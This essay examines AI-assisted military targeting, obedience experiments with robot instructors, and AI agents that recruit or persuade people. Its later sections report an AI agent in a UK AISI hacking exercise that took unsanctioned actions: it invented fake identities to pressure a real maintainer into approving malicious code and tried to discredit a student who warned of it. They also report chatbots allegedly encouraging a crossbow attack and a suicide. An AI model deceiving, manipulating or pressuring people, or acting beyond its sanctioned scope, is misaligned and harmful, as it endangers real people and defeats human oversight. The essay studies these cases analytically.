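If two people examine each target independently, the time halves. The essay in War on the Rocks uses the 86-second figure for the pace of decisions in the Iran war, which in effect assumes a single reviewer. It also treats the pace of the strikes as the pace of the decisions, although planners prepare the targets for an opening attack beforehand. Ten reviewers with two weeks for the same 1,000 targets would have more than three hours for each. Officials told Bloomberg that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault compressed the time for finalising targets, so the shortage of time before the war was partly a political choice.

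Reviewers have less chance to work ahead once the fighting has begun. The Post reported 5,500 American targets by 11 March, or about 460 a day. At that average, ten reviewers would have had about 31 minutes per target.

Fourteen minutes may be too short for a proper check, which could take hours for a complicated site. The reviewer must find out when somebody last confirmed the record, compare a recent image with the one the record is based on, and search other databases for notes that contradict it. The reviewer must also find out who uses the building at the planned hour and estimate how many of them the strike would kill. At Minab, however, a recent satellite image might have been enough to raise doubts. A reviewer who had the image and a reason to open it could have looked at it in 14 minutes, but not in 20 seconds. More time would not have helped a reviewer who had only Maven's summary.

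Reviewers do not have to spend the same time on every target. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of the 1,000 records are more than five years old. With the same total effort, ten reviewers could spend 8 minutes on each of the 900 newer records and 72 minutes on each of the old ones. Software could easily sort the records by age.

### Whether such systems spare civilians

The Minab strike supports the case for better targeting software. Satellite images showed the school, an analyst had noted the changes, and one of CNN's sources said a separate surveillance tool had also detected them, but none of this reached the targeting database. Data fusion is meant to bring such scattered records together, and a program can compare thousands of files with new images without fatigue. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that looks for reasons to disqualify a target and flags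 inconsistencies that people may have missed. Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies, though no figures are public.

People also make such mistakes with far fewer targets to review. In August 2021, American forces misidentified a target in Kabul and killed 10 civilians in a drone strike. If a machine could halve the rate of such errors, refusing to use it would lead to more deaths. The War on the Rocks essay proposes using AI within the process to challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. It concedes that automation bias will grow as AI improves, and that questioning a machine's reasoning may use up the time the machine saves.

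The strongest objection is that armed forces use the saved time to hit more targets. People involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that, before the attack on Iran, Maven had cut staff work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Hehir writes that the United States and Israel claimed 4,000 targets in the first four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State. The comparison is imperfect, since Iran had many more fixed military sites, but it shows what a faster process allows. She also points out that, under the law, commanders weigh the expected civilian harm of each strike separately, so a thousand lawful strikes can add up to thousands of civilian deaths.

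Invented figures show where the two sides disagree. Suppose that staff working without AI prepare 100 targets a day and 2 per cent are wrong, while staff with AI prepare 1,000 and only 0.5 per cent are wrong. Each strike is a quarter as likely to hit the wrong place, but the number of mistaken strikes rises from two to five a day. If the commander would have struck 1,000 targets anyway, there would have been 20 mistakes without AI, so the software has prevented 15. A defender of these systems therefore has to show either that the war would have involved as many strikes without them or that the faster campaign ended the fighting sooner, and neither is obvious for Iran.

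The error rate also depends on people whose job is to find reasons not to strike. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's early work on AI in warfare, told the Post that a faster war needs checks to catch mistakes in the targets that staff nominate. Before the war with Iran, Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's own team had shrunk from ten people to one. Reviews by these teams had become routine, though they were not compulsory. No one from the teams reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because planners had decided not to involve them. It is uncertain whether the teams would have recognised the school, but their work included mapping where civilians were.

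## Experiments in which a machine tells people to harm someone

Psychologists can test in a laboratory whether people respond differently to instructions from a machine than to instructions from a person. Nobody can do this for the Patriot shootdowns or the Minab strike, because those events can't be rerun without the software. In the experiments, a machine instructs one group and a person instructs another, and the psychologists count how many people in each group comply. The participants hurt nobody, although some believed they were doing so. Several of these experiments copy a design that the psychologist Stanley Milgram used at Yale University in 1961 and 1962.

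### Milgram's shock experiments

Milgram recruited members of the public for what he described as a study of punishment and learning. Each participant played the "teacher" and tested the memory of a "learner", Milgram's accomplice. Whenever the learner made a mistake, an experimenter told the teacher to give him an electric shock, 15 volts stronger each time, up to 450 volts. The shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter used set phrases that began with "Please continue" and ended with "You have no other choice, you must go on". In the first version, which Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 participants continued to 450 volts.

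That result made Milgram famous, but he ran 23 versions of the experiment, and obedience varied widely between them. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined the 21 versions in which obeying meant going to 450 volts. Of the 740 participants, 323 (43.6 per cent) went that far. The table shows some of the versions.

| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else pressed the switches while the participant read out the words | 37 of 40 |
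| The learner cried out from another room | 25 of 40 |
| The learner sat in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| The participant held the learner's hand on a metal plate | 12 of 40 |
| The experimenter left and gave a phone number | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters gave opposite orders | 4 of 20 |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other teachers, both actors, refused to go on | 4 of 40 |
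| The participant chose the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Some versions differed in several ways at once, so Haslam and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The method gives each feature a coefficient *B*, and

odds of obeying with the feature = *e*ᴮ × odds without it.

Having someone else press the switches multiplied the odds of obedience by about nine (*B* = 2.22). The experimenter's absence cut the odds to about a third (*B* = −1.14), which would reduce obedience from 63 per cent to about 35 in the version in which 25 of 40 obeyed. Leaving the voltage to the participants instead of ordering an increase had the largest effect, cutting the odds by about 94 per cent. In a later experiment with 40 people in each of four conditions, Dolinski also found that the experimenter's presence raised obedience and the learner's presence lowered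 it.

These figures do not measure how many people would harm a stranger when ordered to. *Manufacturing Pessimism* cites historical research suggesting that Milgram adjusted the procedure until it produced high obedience. Recordings show that his experimenter often went beyond the scripted prompts, and many participants seem to have doubted that the shocks were real. We can learn more from the differences between versions than from any single percentage, although those differences could partly reflect how believable each version was.

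### Why people obeyed

Psychologists still disagree about why so many participants continued, and their explanations have different implications for machines. According to *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication*, Milgram considered several explanations before settling on the "agentic state" in a 1974 book. He thought that people in a hierarchy can stop acting on their own judgement and carry out an authority's wishes without feeling fully responsible. If he was right, a machine could take the experimenter's place only if people accepted it as an authority, or at least as the voice of one.

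The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam argue instead that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the study's scientific purpose, an explanation they call "engaged followership". If they are right, a machine would need no authority of its own. People would only have to be convinced that it served a goal they already shared, such as a missile crew's wish to protect the troops behind it.

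Some evidence supports this view. *Engaged followership and toxic science* reports that in interviews after the experiment, 11 of 46 participants said without prompting that they had continued because the research was important. *Shock Treatment* notes that Milgram later reconciled participants to what they had done by convincing them that science justified the suffering. But in both cases the experiment was already over, and participants had good reason to want a justification.

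Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram's explanation in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They point out that participants were visibly stressed, which would be odd if they were simply committed to the cause. They also cite *Doubting the power of prestige* (Grzyb, Doliński and colleagues, 2025), in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were in a commercial marketing test. This is a serious problem for the idea that devotion to science explains obedience, though people can also feel committed to finishing a job they have agreed to do.

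Only the last of the experimenter's four phrases was an outright order, and it always led to refusal. The agentic state doesn't easily explain this, because someone who had surrendered to authority should have found the order hardest to resist. Grzyb and Dolinski answer that the order broke the promise that participants could leave whenever they liked, and that a polite request from an authority can already work as a command.

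A simpler explanation is that people dislike defying someone to his face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis of the versions of Milgram's experiment, in which an average of 55 per cent of participants completed the experiment when stopping required a direct clash with the experimenter, compared with 11 per cent when it did not. If embarrassment was the main reason people obeyed, they should obey a robot less than a person, because they don't need to worry about being rude to it.

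### A robot in the experimenter's place

Ethics committees no longer allow Milgram's full procedure, but some accept a shortened one that stops at the tenth of the 30 switches, marked 150 volts. Grzyb and Dolinski describe a version with a human experimenter, in which an actor plays a psychology professor and a rigged draw always makes the real participant the teacher. The participant receives a 45-volt shock as a demonstration and hears the learner grunt at the lower switches and cry out at the higher ones. Participants hear or read at least three times that they can leave and keep their payment. Of the 40 who only tested the learner, 36 pressed all ten switches.

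In the same study, 40 participants first spent about eight minutes teaching the learner, and 31 of them pressed all ten switches. The difference could be due to chance, but the experimenter also had to urge this group on more often. That fits Milgram's finding that people were less willing to shock someone they knew.

In *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023) used the shortened procedure to compare obedience to a humanoid robot with obedience to a professor, testing 20 people with each. Science in Poland's *People will do harm when a robot tells them to* reports that 18 people in each group, or 90 per cent, pressed all ten switches. The two who defied the professor stopped at the seventh and ninth switches, and the two who defied the robot both stopped at the eighth. Maj said that, as far as the researchers knew, nobody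 had previously shown that people would harm another person because a robot told them to.

Grzyb and colleagues concluded that it made no difference to participants' reactions whether a professor or a robot gave the instructions. Their experiment was too small to establish that. Suppose that a share *p* of all such people would obey the robot to the end. The chance that at least 18 of 20 would do so is

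190*p*¹⁸(1 − *p*)² + 20*p*¹⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*²⁰.

If the true rate of obedience were below about 68 per cent, the chance that 18 or more people would obey would be less than 2.5 per cent. If the rate were above about 99 per cent, it would be very unlikely that only 18 or fewer would obey. The true rate could therefore plausibly lie anywhere between 68 and 99 per cent, and the range for the professor is just as wide.

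The comparison could have missed even a large difference in how many people obeyed the professor and the robot. Because 18 of 20 people obeyed the professor, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, would have found a significant difference only if 11 or fewer had obeyed the robot.

Ending the procedure early also made it harder to detect any difference between a robot and a human giving the orders. Nearly everyone obeys a human as far as 150 volts, so a robot could hardly get more obedience, and it might have got less at the higher switches, which nobody reached. The study shows that most people will go some way towards hurting a stranger when a robot gives the orders, but it cannot show that a robot has as much authority as a professor.

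The robot was also not acting independently. The researchers had written its behaviour, recruited the participants and set up the room. Participants could reasonably assume that the researchers wanted the instructions followed and had made sure that nobody would be seriously harmed, so obeying the robot may have been a way of obeying the researchers.

### Dull tasks, where people obeyed robots less

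Experiments with harmless work have found clearer differences between obedience to robots and obedience to people. *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance* (Maj, Grzyb and colleagues, 2025) reports that 63 per cent of participants obeyed a robot and 75 per cent obeyed a human. Participants had to change the extensions of computer files, and their supervisor urged them to continue if they paused for more than ten seconds or seemed reluctant. According to SWPS University, where the researchers work, participants changed an average of 224 files under the robot and 355 under the human.

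The university also reports that participants took an average of 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 with the human, a much bigger gap than in the number of files. A few participants who almost stopped working may have raised the average for the robot, so the file counts are probably a better guide to typical behavior.

Haring, Satterfield and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested people more like a military crew. Participants searched blurred radar images for hostile vehicles while a "coach" commented on their results. They could ask to move on to a test when they felt ready, but the coach urged them to keep practising the first four times they asked. The researchers measured how long people kept practising after their first request.

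Among 91 cadets at the US Air Force Academy, those with a human coach continued for about 28 minutes on average, and those with one of three robots for about 8 to 11 minutes. A robot about six feet tall did no better at keeping cadets going than a small humanoid or a modified vacuum cleaner. In an earlier group of 60 civilians, the averages were about 22 minutes with a human and 10 with a robot. Military training therefore did not seem to make people more obedient to robots, although Haring and colleagues did not formally test the difference between the two groups.

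Rank may explain part of the human coach's advantage among the cadets. The coach was a fourth-year cadet and most participants were in their first year, so they may have deferred to a senior. The robots had no rank and were backed only by an experimenter who introduced them and then left the room. Some participants also complained that the coaches' feedback did not help them, and people may forgive unhelpful advice more readily from a person than from a machine.

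Both studies' results are what one would expect if people obey partly to avoid an awkward confrontation. But even when a robot gave the instructions, many people kept doing work they wanted to stop. The cadets and civilians also searched about as accurately when robots directed them as when the human did.

People may find it harder to refuse a robot when they think it knows how to keep them safe. Science in Poland describes earlier research in which a robot guided people out of a building on fire. Most followed its directions even when it sent them towards a dark room with no visible exit.

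### Simulated decisions to kill

Milgram's participants knew they were supposed to be hurting an innocent person, but the Patriot and *Gettysburg* crews thought they were destroying missiles. An experiment that resembles the crews' situation has to mislead people about what they are attacking, instead of ordering them to do something they know is wrong.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which participants imagined sending a drone to 12 places, some occupied by enemies and others by civilian allies. At each place they saw eight aerial photographs, one after another, for 0.65 seconds each. Half the photographs carried a symbol for enemies and half a symbol for allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried.

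Participants gave an answer and rated their confidence in it. After a robot agreed or disagreed, they answered and rated their confidence again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, and had told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so they could not avoid harm by never firing.

Holbrook and colleagues ran the experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and then with 423 people online. The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. It did not analyse the images, and it disagreed with the participant's first answer in half of the rounds, whether or not that answer was right.

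| Result | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer after the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Changed the answer after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to kill or spare after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answer correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants' last figure is worse than they would have scored by tossing a coin. The robot disagreed at random, but most first answers were right, so most of its objections were wrong. The loss of accuracy applies only to the rounds in which it disagreed. Participants hardly ever changed their answers when it agreed, so over all 12 rounds the loss would be about half as large, or roughly 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group.

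When the robot agreed, people changed their answers in only 1 or 2 per cent of rounds, so its disagreement, rather than simply being asked again, must have caused nearly all the reversals. The experiment shows that people deferred too much to a machine, but it can't show whether they deferred more than they would have to a person, because nobody received the same advice from a human.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest that participants could have inferred from the frequent disagreement that the robot was faulty. That would have been difficult. If a participant is right with probability *a* and a robot is independently right with probability *r*, then

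share of rounds with disagreement = *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*r*.

A student who was right 72 per cent of the time would disagree with a robot that was right 90 per cent of the time in about 32 per cent of rounds, or four out of 12. The actual robot disagreed in six rounds. This was a weak clue, because even a robot that accurate would disagree at least six times in about one session in six. For a participant who thought she was only guessing, *a* is 50 per cent, so the formula gives 50 per cent however accurate the robot is.

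Many participants were in roughly that position. Average confidence in their first answers was about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who changed an answer had been less confident than those who kept it. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task above their own. Someone with those beliefs has a sensible reason to follow the robot. But participants were mistaken to believe in its ability without any record of how often it had been right, which the researchers never gave them.

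A humanlike appearance made little difference. The students changed their minds about as often with a life-size robot in the room as with a projection of it. Online, people changed their answers in 67.9 per cent of disagreements with an animated humanoid, 68.9 per cent with a machine that talked but did not look human, and 65.1 per cent with a machine that gave its opinions only in a text box.

Participants changed their answers less often when they had first identified the people on the ground as civilians. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people may be harder to persuade to harm someone than to hold back. This is only mildly reassuring, because participants also reversed decisions to spare people, and the risk is greater if a real system wrongly recommends attacks more often than it wrongly advises against them.

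The researchers propose making people think before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. More time to think could hardly have helped them, since they could not look at the symbol again. More time might help staff who can check a target against a recent photograph.

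Unlike Skitka's students, who had accurate gauges, Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to check the machine against. Their situation was more like that of the Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado. The two experiments suggest that people rely on a machine both when they have other evidence but fail to use it and when they lack other evidence. Better displays and more data would mainly help when they lack it.

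### Cadets and an adviser they had known for months

Most of these experiments pair a person with a machine for an hour or less. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Both kinds of adviser helped with tasks such as gathering intelligence and checking targets.

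The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose between the lives of soldiers and civilians. Their five options ranged from one in which all the soldiers would die and all the civilians would live (about 6 million deaths) to one in which all the civilians would die and all the soldiers would live (about 4 million deaths). The other three divided the losses between the two groups.

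Each cadet first chose without advice. The adviser then recommended in writing minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, and the cadet chose again. The same adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths, although more soldiers would die, and the cadet made a final choice.

After the first advice, 30 of the 62 cadets (48 per cent) changed their choice. The proportion was almost the same whether the advice came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21). After the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again, as did six cadets who had kept their choice the first time. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice. Of all 62 cadets, 19 ended with a choice that protected civilians more than their original choice did, and only one ended with a choice that protected them less.

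Tossell and colleagues describe the second change as a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values. They cannot distinguish this from simple obedience to the latest advice, because all the cadets heard the case for fewer total deaths first and the case for civilians second. The second recommendation may have swayed more people because it came last, because it matched what the cadets already believed, or because it let them undo a choice they regretted. Giving half of the cadets the advice in the opposite order could have helped separate these explanations.

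The study also lacked a group that answered all three times without advice. Some cadets would probably have changed their minds anyway, since the choice was hard and had no right answer. That is unlikely to explain the whole result, because such changes should go in both directions, and nearly all the cadets who changed moved towards whatever the adviser had just recommended. But even adding a group without advice would not show whether cadets were influenced by the adviser or only by the argument. A printed note saying that one option caused the fewest deaths might have worked just as well.

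The cadets' explanations suggest that the argument mattered more. Many wrote about the number of deaths, the innocence of civilians or the duty of soldiers to accept risk. No more than 8 per cent said they had simply followed the adviser. Several were openly suspicious of the robot, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These explanations are limited evidence, because people do not always know what influenced them, and an officer in training may not want to admit deferring to a machine.

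The robot and the human may not have been equally influential, even though their results were similar. The groups were so small that the robot's true effect could have been anywhere from about 25 percentage points weaker than the human's to 27 points stronger. The advice was also written in both cases, so the main difference when the cadets made their choices was their memory of who was giving it.

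### What carries over to trained crews

None of these experiments reproduces the conditions in a missile battery or a targeting cell. Holbrook and colleagues say their task is nothing like real military identification, and the cadets' war was hypothetical. Crews know that their weapons are real, which may make them more careful. They may also be protecting their own lives, a reason to fire that students in a laboratory don't have.

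Training can teach a crew how often its system is wrong and when to doubt it, which Holbrook's participants could not learn. It can also teach a crew to trust its system too much, as it did with Patriot. Haring's study of Air Force cadets gives no reason to think that soldiers defer to robots more than civilians do. But the cadets had never relied on those robots for protection, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to how a crew would act after months with a dependable system.

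Participants in today's experiments can also leave without penalty, whereas a soldier who ignores a procedure may be punished, and one who ignores a correct warning may get colleagues killed. Both risks are reasons to expect more compliance in a real crew than in a laboratory. But some participants probably complied because they trusted a university not to let them hurt anyone, and crews have no such reassurance.

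In all of these experiments, people chose the machine, introduced it and gave it a role, so the experiments cannot show how much authority a robot would have without them. This limitation matters less for military crews, because commanders also vouch for the machines their crews use. An officer who tells a crew to trust the display lends it some of his own authority. In Milgram's experiments, obedience fell when the experimenter left the room. It would therefore be worth testing whether crews question a machine more when the officer who vouched for it is away, and the test would not need to simulate a killing.

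How crews divide their work may matter more than whether their adviser looks human. Participants in Milgram's experiments were most obedient when they only read out the words and someone else pressed the switches. An analyst who adds a name to a list, or an operator who confirms a track before another person fires, plays a similarly indirect part. Participants were also more obedient when they were farther from the victim, and an air-defence crew usually sees its target only as a symbol.

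The same experiments support the Navy's demand for "forceful backup". When two other teachers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 participants went to the top switch. Those two were actors told to refuse, so the result shows how much an open refusal can achieve but doesn't measure how often a real crew member will risk one. Forceful backup would also help less if everyone in the room believed the same false display, because nobody would see a reason to object.

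Language models can influence such decisions without a body. In Holbrook's experiment, a text box was almost as persuasive as a humanoid, and Tossell's advisers gave their moral advice in writing. Tossell and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, which found that ChatGPT's moral advice influenced users' judgements even though it was inconsistent. Holbrook's robot could do little more than repeat that it disagreed. A language model can give reasons, answer objections and adapt its case to the reader, so results from simpler machines may underestimate its influence. But a careful crew can also check the reasons a model gives, which they cannot do with a bare symbol on a console.

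## AI systems that recruit or persuade people to act for them

An AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, can get people to act by advertising a paid job, sending messages or holding long personal conversations. Unlike missile crews, who trust their consoles partly because officers have told them to, these people have no superior vouching for the machine and no duty to obey it. Whoever built the agent and set it running may never have asked for what it then got people to do.

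### Helpers who cannot see the whole plan

Paying people is the most direct method. Some online marketplaces let software post a job, pick an applicant and collect the results without a person typing anything. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) point out in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that workers on such a site see only the description of their own task, not its purpose. One person might photograph an entrance, another phone to ask about opening hours and a third deliver a parcel. Each job is ordinary, and none of the three needs to know that the others exist. A ship's crew given only a target's coordinates also knows little about the attack, but it knows that it is firing a weapon.

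Splitting a job has a cost for whoever is behind it, because more people get a chance to notice something. If *n* helpers each have a chance *s* of becoming suspicious and stopping the plan, then

chance that the plan goes through = (1 − *s*)ⁿ.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a single helper who saw the whole of a criminal plan would stop it 80 per cent of the time, so that it succeeded 20 per cent of the time. If the plan is split among ten helpers who each have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. If each has a 15 per cent chance, it succeeds only about 20 per cent of the time, as it did with one helper. Splitting the plan therefore helps the agent only when every piece looks very ordinary. To stop the plan, a helper has to tell someone who can act, because if he merely turns the job down, the agent can hire someone else.

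### RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans to do the real-world*, people post profiles with their skills and location, and agents find them through a software interface and assign tasks. Agents pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* lists making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events as examples of the work.

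The company's founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims on the website of Y Combinator, an investor in start-ups, that it reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue within two weeks. If both figures are right, that is about four cents a month per user, and the number of registered users doesn't measure how many people have been hired through the site.

There is little independent evidence of completed work. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 public listings on 20 February 2026, which together offered 12,049 places for workers. The site marked 37 listings as completed, but 35 of those showed no worker in any place. They write at one point that 97.4 per cent of listings were at least partly filled, which conflicts with their tables. The tables show that 0.8 per cent of places were filled, and a count of 295 filled places elsewhere in the text would still make it only 2.4 per cent.

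It is also unclear how many of the employers were machines. Of the 303 listings, 99 came through software channels, but a person can use those channels too. Some accounts look automated. One posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Another, called "Cursor Agent", posted seven design and programming jobs, apparently from inside a code editor and perhaps without the programmer's knowledge. But a person running a simple script could have produced the same pattern.

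The second snapshot is from *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, for which YeckehZaare (2026) examined 981 listings on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Requesters had cancelled 531. After he removed promotions and other posts that offered no task, 779 remained. Of these, 72 had site labels attributing them to an agent or bot, though users may have chosen the labels themselves. Those 72 came from only 20 account names. Nearly half of the 779 involved some action in the physical world. He studied advertisements, so his figures do not show that anybody did the work.

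Some of the February listings were plainly suspicious. Requesters asked people to open e-mail accounts in bulk or impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. An account using a software channel requested delivery of an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The item could have been a birthday present or something much more harmful. Neither study documents a worker who harmed someone on an AI agent's instructions.

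### An agent that invented people to press a stranger

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to pressure a real person into helping it, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. *Incident Report* (2026) describes the case and comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests what new models can do. AISI had run a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

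One agent, running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, tried to solve the exercise by getting malicious code into a real open-source project. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer, who may be a volunteer or an employee, has to approve each one. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code, but the maintainer refused.

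A bystander, 24-year-old Texas student Sinan Can Demir, warned the maintainer that the proposed change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent then used a second account to try to discredit him. iTnews' *How a Texas student blew the whistle on a rogue AI hacking* reports that Demir learned only later that he had been arguing with an AI agent. Fake accounts can make it look as if several people agree and so put pressure on the one person who still objects. Demir's warning worked against that pressure, much as two open refusals did in Milgram's experiments.

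AISI's staff chose the goal and opened the internet connection. They had not thought it necessary to forbid the agent to manipulate people. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within its intended scope. But AISI found similar behaviour in runs with the right instructions, so the faulty prompt cannot fully explain why the model chose to deceive a stranger.

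The institute is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. The maintainer would have faced the same pressure whether or not the model thought they were part of the exercise, but if it did, its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do to someone it knew to be real.

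AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, about one in five. This rate is not an estimate for ordinary use, where the filters are on. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and public messages that later agents found and used. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases the actions failed only because people were vigilant.

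### A chatbot companion and a plan to kill the Queen

On Christmas morning 2021, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. For about three weeks he had exchanged long messages with "Sarai", a companion he had created on Replika, an app that offers artificial friends and partners. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023) sets out what they wrote.

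On 5 December, Chail told the chatbot that he was an assassin and asked whether it still loved him. Eight days later he asked whether he was mad or delusional, and it said it did not think so. When he asked on 22 December whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. On Christmas Eve he wrote that he would die the next day. The chatbot replied that it would never let that happen, but agreed that they would be united in death. He later told a psychiatrist that this prospect had been quite a big motive.

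Chail already had his plan when he joined Replika on 2 December 2021. He had conceived it early that year, mainly as revenge for the massacre of Indians at Amritsar in 1919, and had applied for military and police jobs partly to get close to the royal family. He had bought the crossbow on 9 November. The psychiatrist treating him thought that a lonely, depressed and suicidal man would have been particularly vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's psychiatrist disagreed with much of that diagnosis but also thought the supportive programming might have reinforced Chail's intentions.

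The chatbot also seems to have helped stop him. On 11 December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told the police that he remembered this while hiding in the castle grounds, realised he was not a killer and walked up to the officer. Hilliard accepted that this was why Chail gave up. The contradictory replies suggest that the program was responding to the mood of each message instead of steering him towards an attack, though the sentencing remarks contain only extracts from the conversation.

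Hilliard found that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the offence but still bore significant responsibility because he had formed the plan while he was well. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, beginning in a secure hospital, and a further five on licence. Lee (2023) noted in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years* that nobody else in Britain had gone to prison for treason in more than 40 years. Only Chail was on trial, so the court did not have to decide whether Replika's makers bore any blame.

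### The lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas

Joel Gavalas sued Google in March 2026 over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida who killed himself on 2 October 2025. Jonathan was facing a divorce and a domestic violence charge when he began talking to Google's chatbot Gemini, the Miami Herald reported. The complaint, which the newspaper quotes, alleges that Gemini made him believe it was conscious, loved him, and needed him to fight a war for its release from "digital captivity".

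The suit alleges that Gemini sent him on missions to seize a synthetic body for it to inhabit, and that he drove to a storage centre near Miami's airport armed with knives. O'Brien (2026) also reports an allegation that he was to stage a "catastrophic accident" there and destroy all records and witnesses. The mission failed, and the complaint alleges that Gemini then urged him to take his own life.

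Google replied that Gemini had told Gavalas it was an AI and had referred him to a crisis hotline many times, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*. The company said it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or suggest self-harm. Its reply and the father's account could both be true. Chail's chatbot told him one day that it was "a robot through and through" and the next that its love was real, and he went on believing in it despite the reminder.

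If the allegations are true, Gemini supplied the plan, whereas Chail's chatbot did not. However, a complaint presents only one side, using messages chosen to support it. The complete logs would show whether Gavalas or Gemini first mentioned the airport and the weapons, and how Gemini responded whenever Gavalas expressed doubt.

### Innocent agency and the missing criminal

Criminal law has long dealt with people who get others to commit crimes unknowingly. Suppose a woman gives a courier a sealed box that she knows contains a bomb and tells him it contains books. Because the courier lacks the guilty mind that the crime requires, the doctrine of innocent agency treats him as her instrument and holds her responsible as if she had delivered the bomb herself.

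The doctrine needs a guilty person behind the innocent one. If the woman tells an AI agent to arrange the delivery, she is still that person, and the agent is simply another instrument. The difficulty arises when she asked only for something lawful, such as making money, and the agent chose a crime as the means. An AI system is not a legal person, and a court cannot convict it. The courier did not know and the woman did not intend, which leaves the kind of responsibility gap that worried Matthias. The details differ between countries, but the main possibilities are these:

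| What people knew or intended | Likely result in criminal law |
|---|---|
| The user told the agent to commit the crime | The user is guilty, as if he had done it himself |
| The helper knew what the job was for | The helper is guilty |
| The helper suspected a crime and avoided finding out | Many courts would treat this as knowledge |
| Nobody knew or intended it | Nobody is guilty of a crime that requires intent, but someone may be guilty of one based on recklessness or gross negligence |

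The usual reply is that the gap is narrower than it looks. An employer who tells a human assistant to make money and not to ask questions still faces some consequences for what the assistant does. Civil claims often don't require intent. A victim could argue that the deployer carelessly gave an agent money and internet access without limits or supervision, that the maker sold a defective product, or that a platform kept carrying suspicious listings after warnings. The Gavalas suit makes similar claims of faulty design, negligence and wrongful death, according to the ABA Journal's *Google's AI platform incited man’s death by suicide and ‘mass casualty' attempt*.

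This reply is mostly right, and it gets stronger as incidents accumulate, because negligence usually depends on whether the harm was foreseeable. Before the summer of 2026, a company could reasonably say it had not expected an agent to invent people and manipulate a stranger, since AISI had not expected it either. That claim is harder to make for anyone who has read AISI's report.

But a victim must first find the deployer. On RentAHuman in February, 300 of the 303 listings described the requester as human, including every one posted through a software channel, so workers had no reliable way to tell who or what was hiring them. The platform is in the best position to check because it holds the account and payment records. Mehta and Deshkumar tried seven simple screening rules on the listings. The rules flagged 52 listings, only one of which they considered harmless. They wrote the rules after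 studying the same listings, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones, especially once requesters learned to reword their posts. Compensation also does not fully replace a conviction, because a company can treat damages as a business cost and a family may want a court to find that somebody committed a crime.

### When recruitment becomes compulsion

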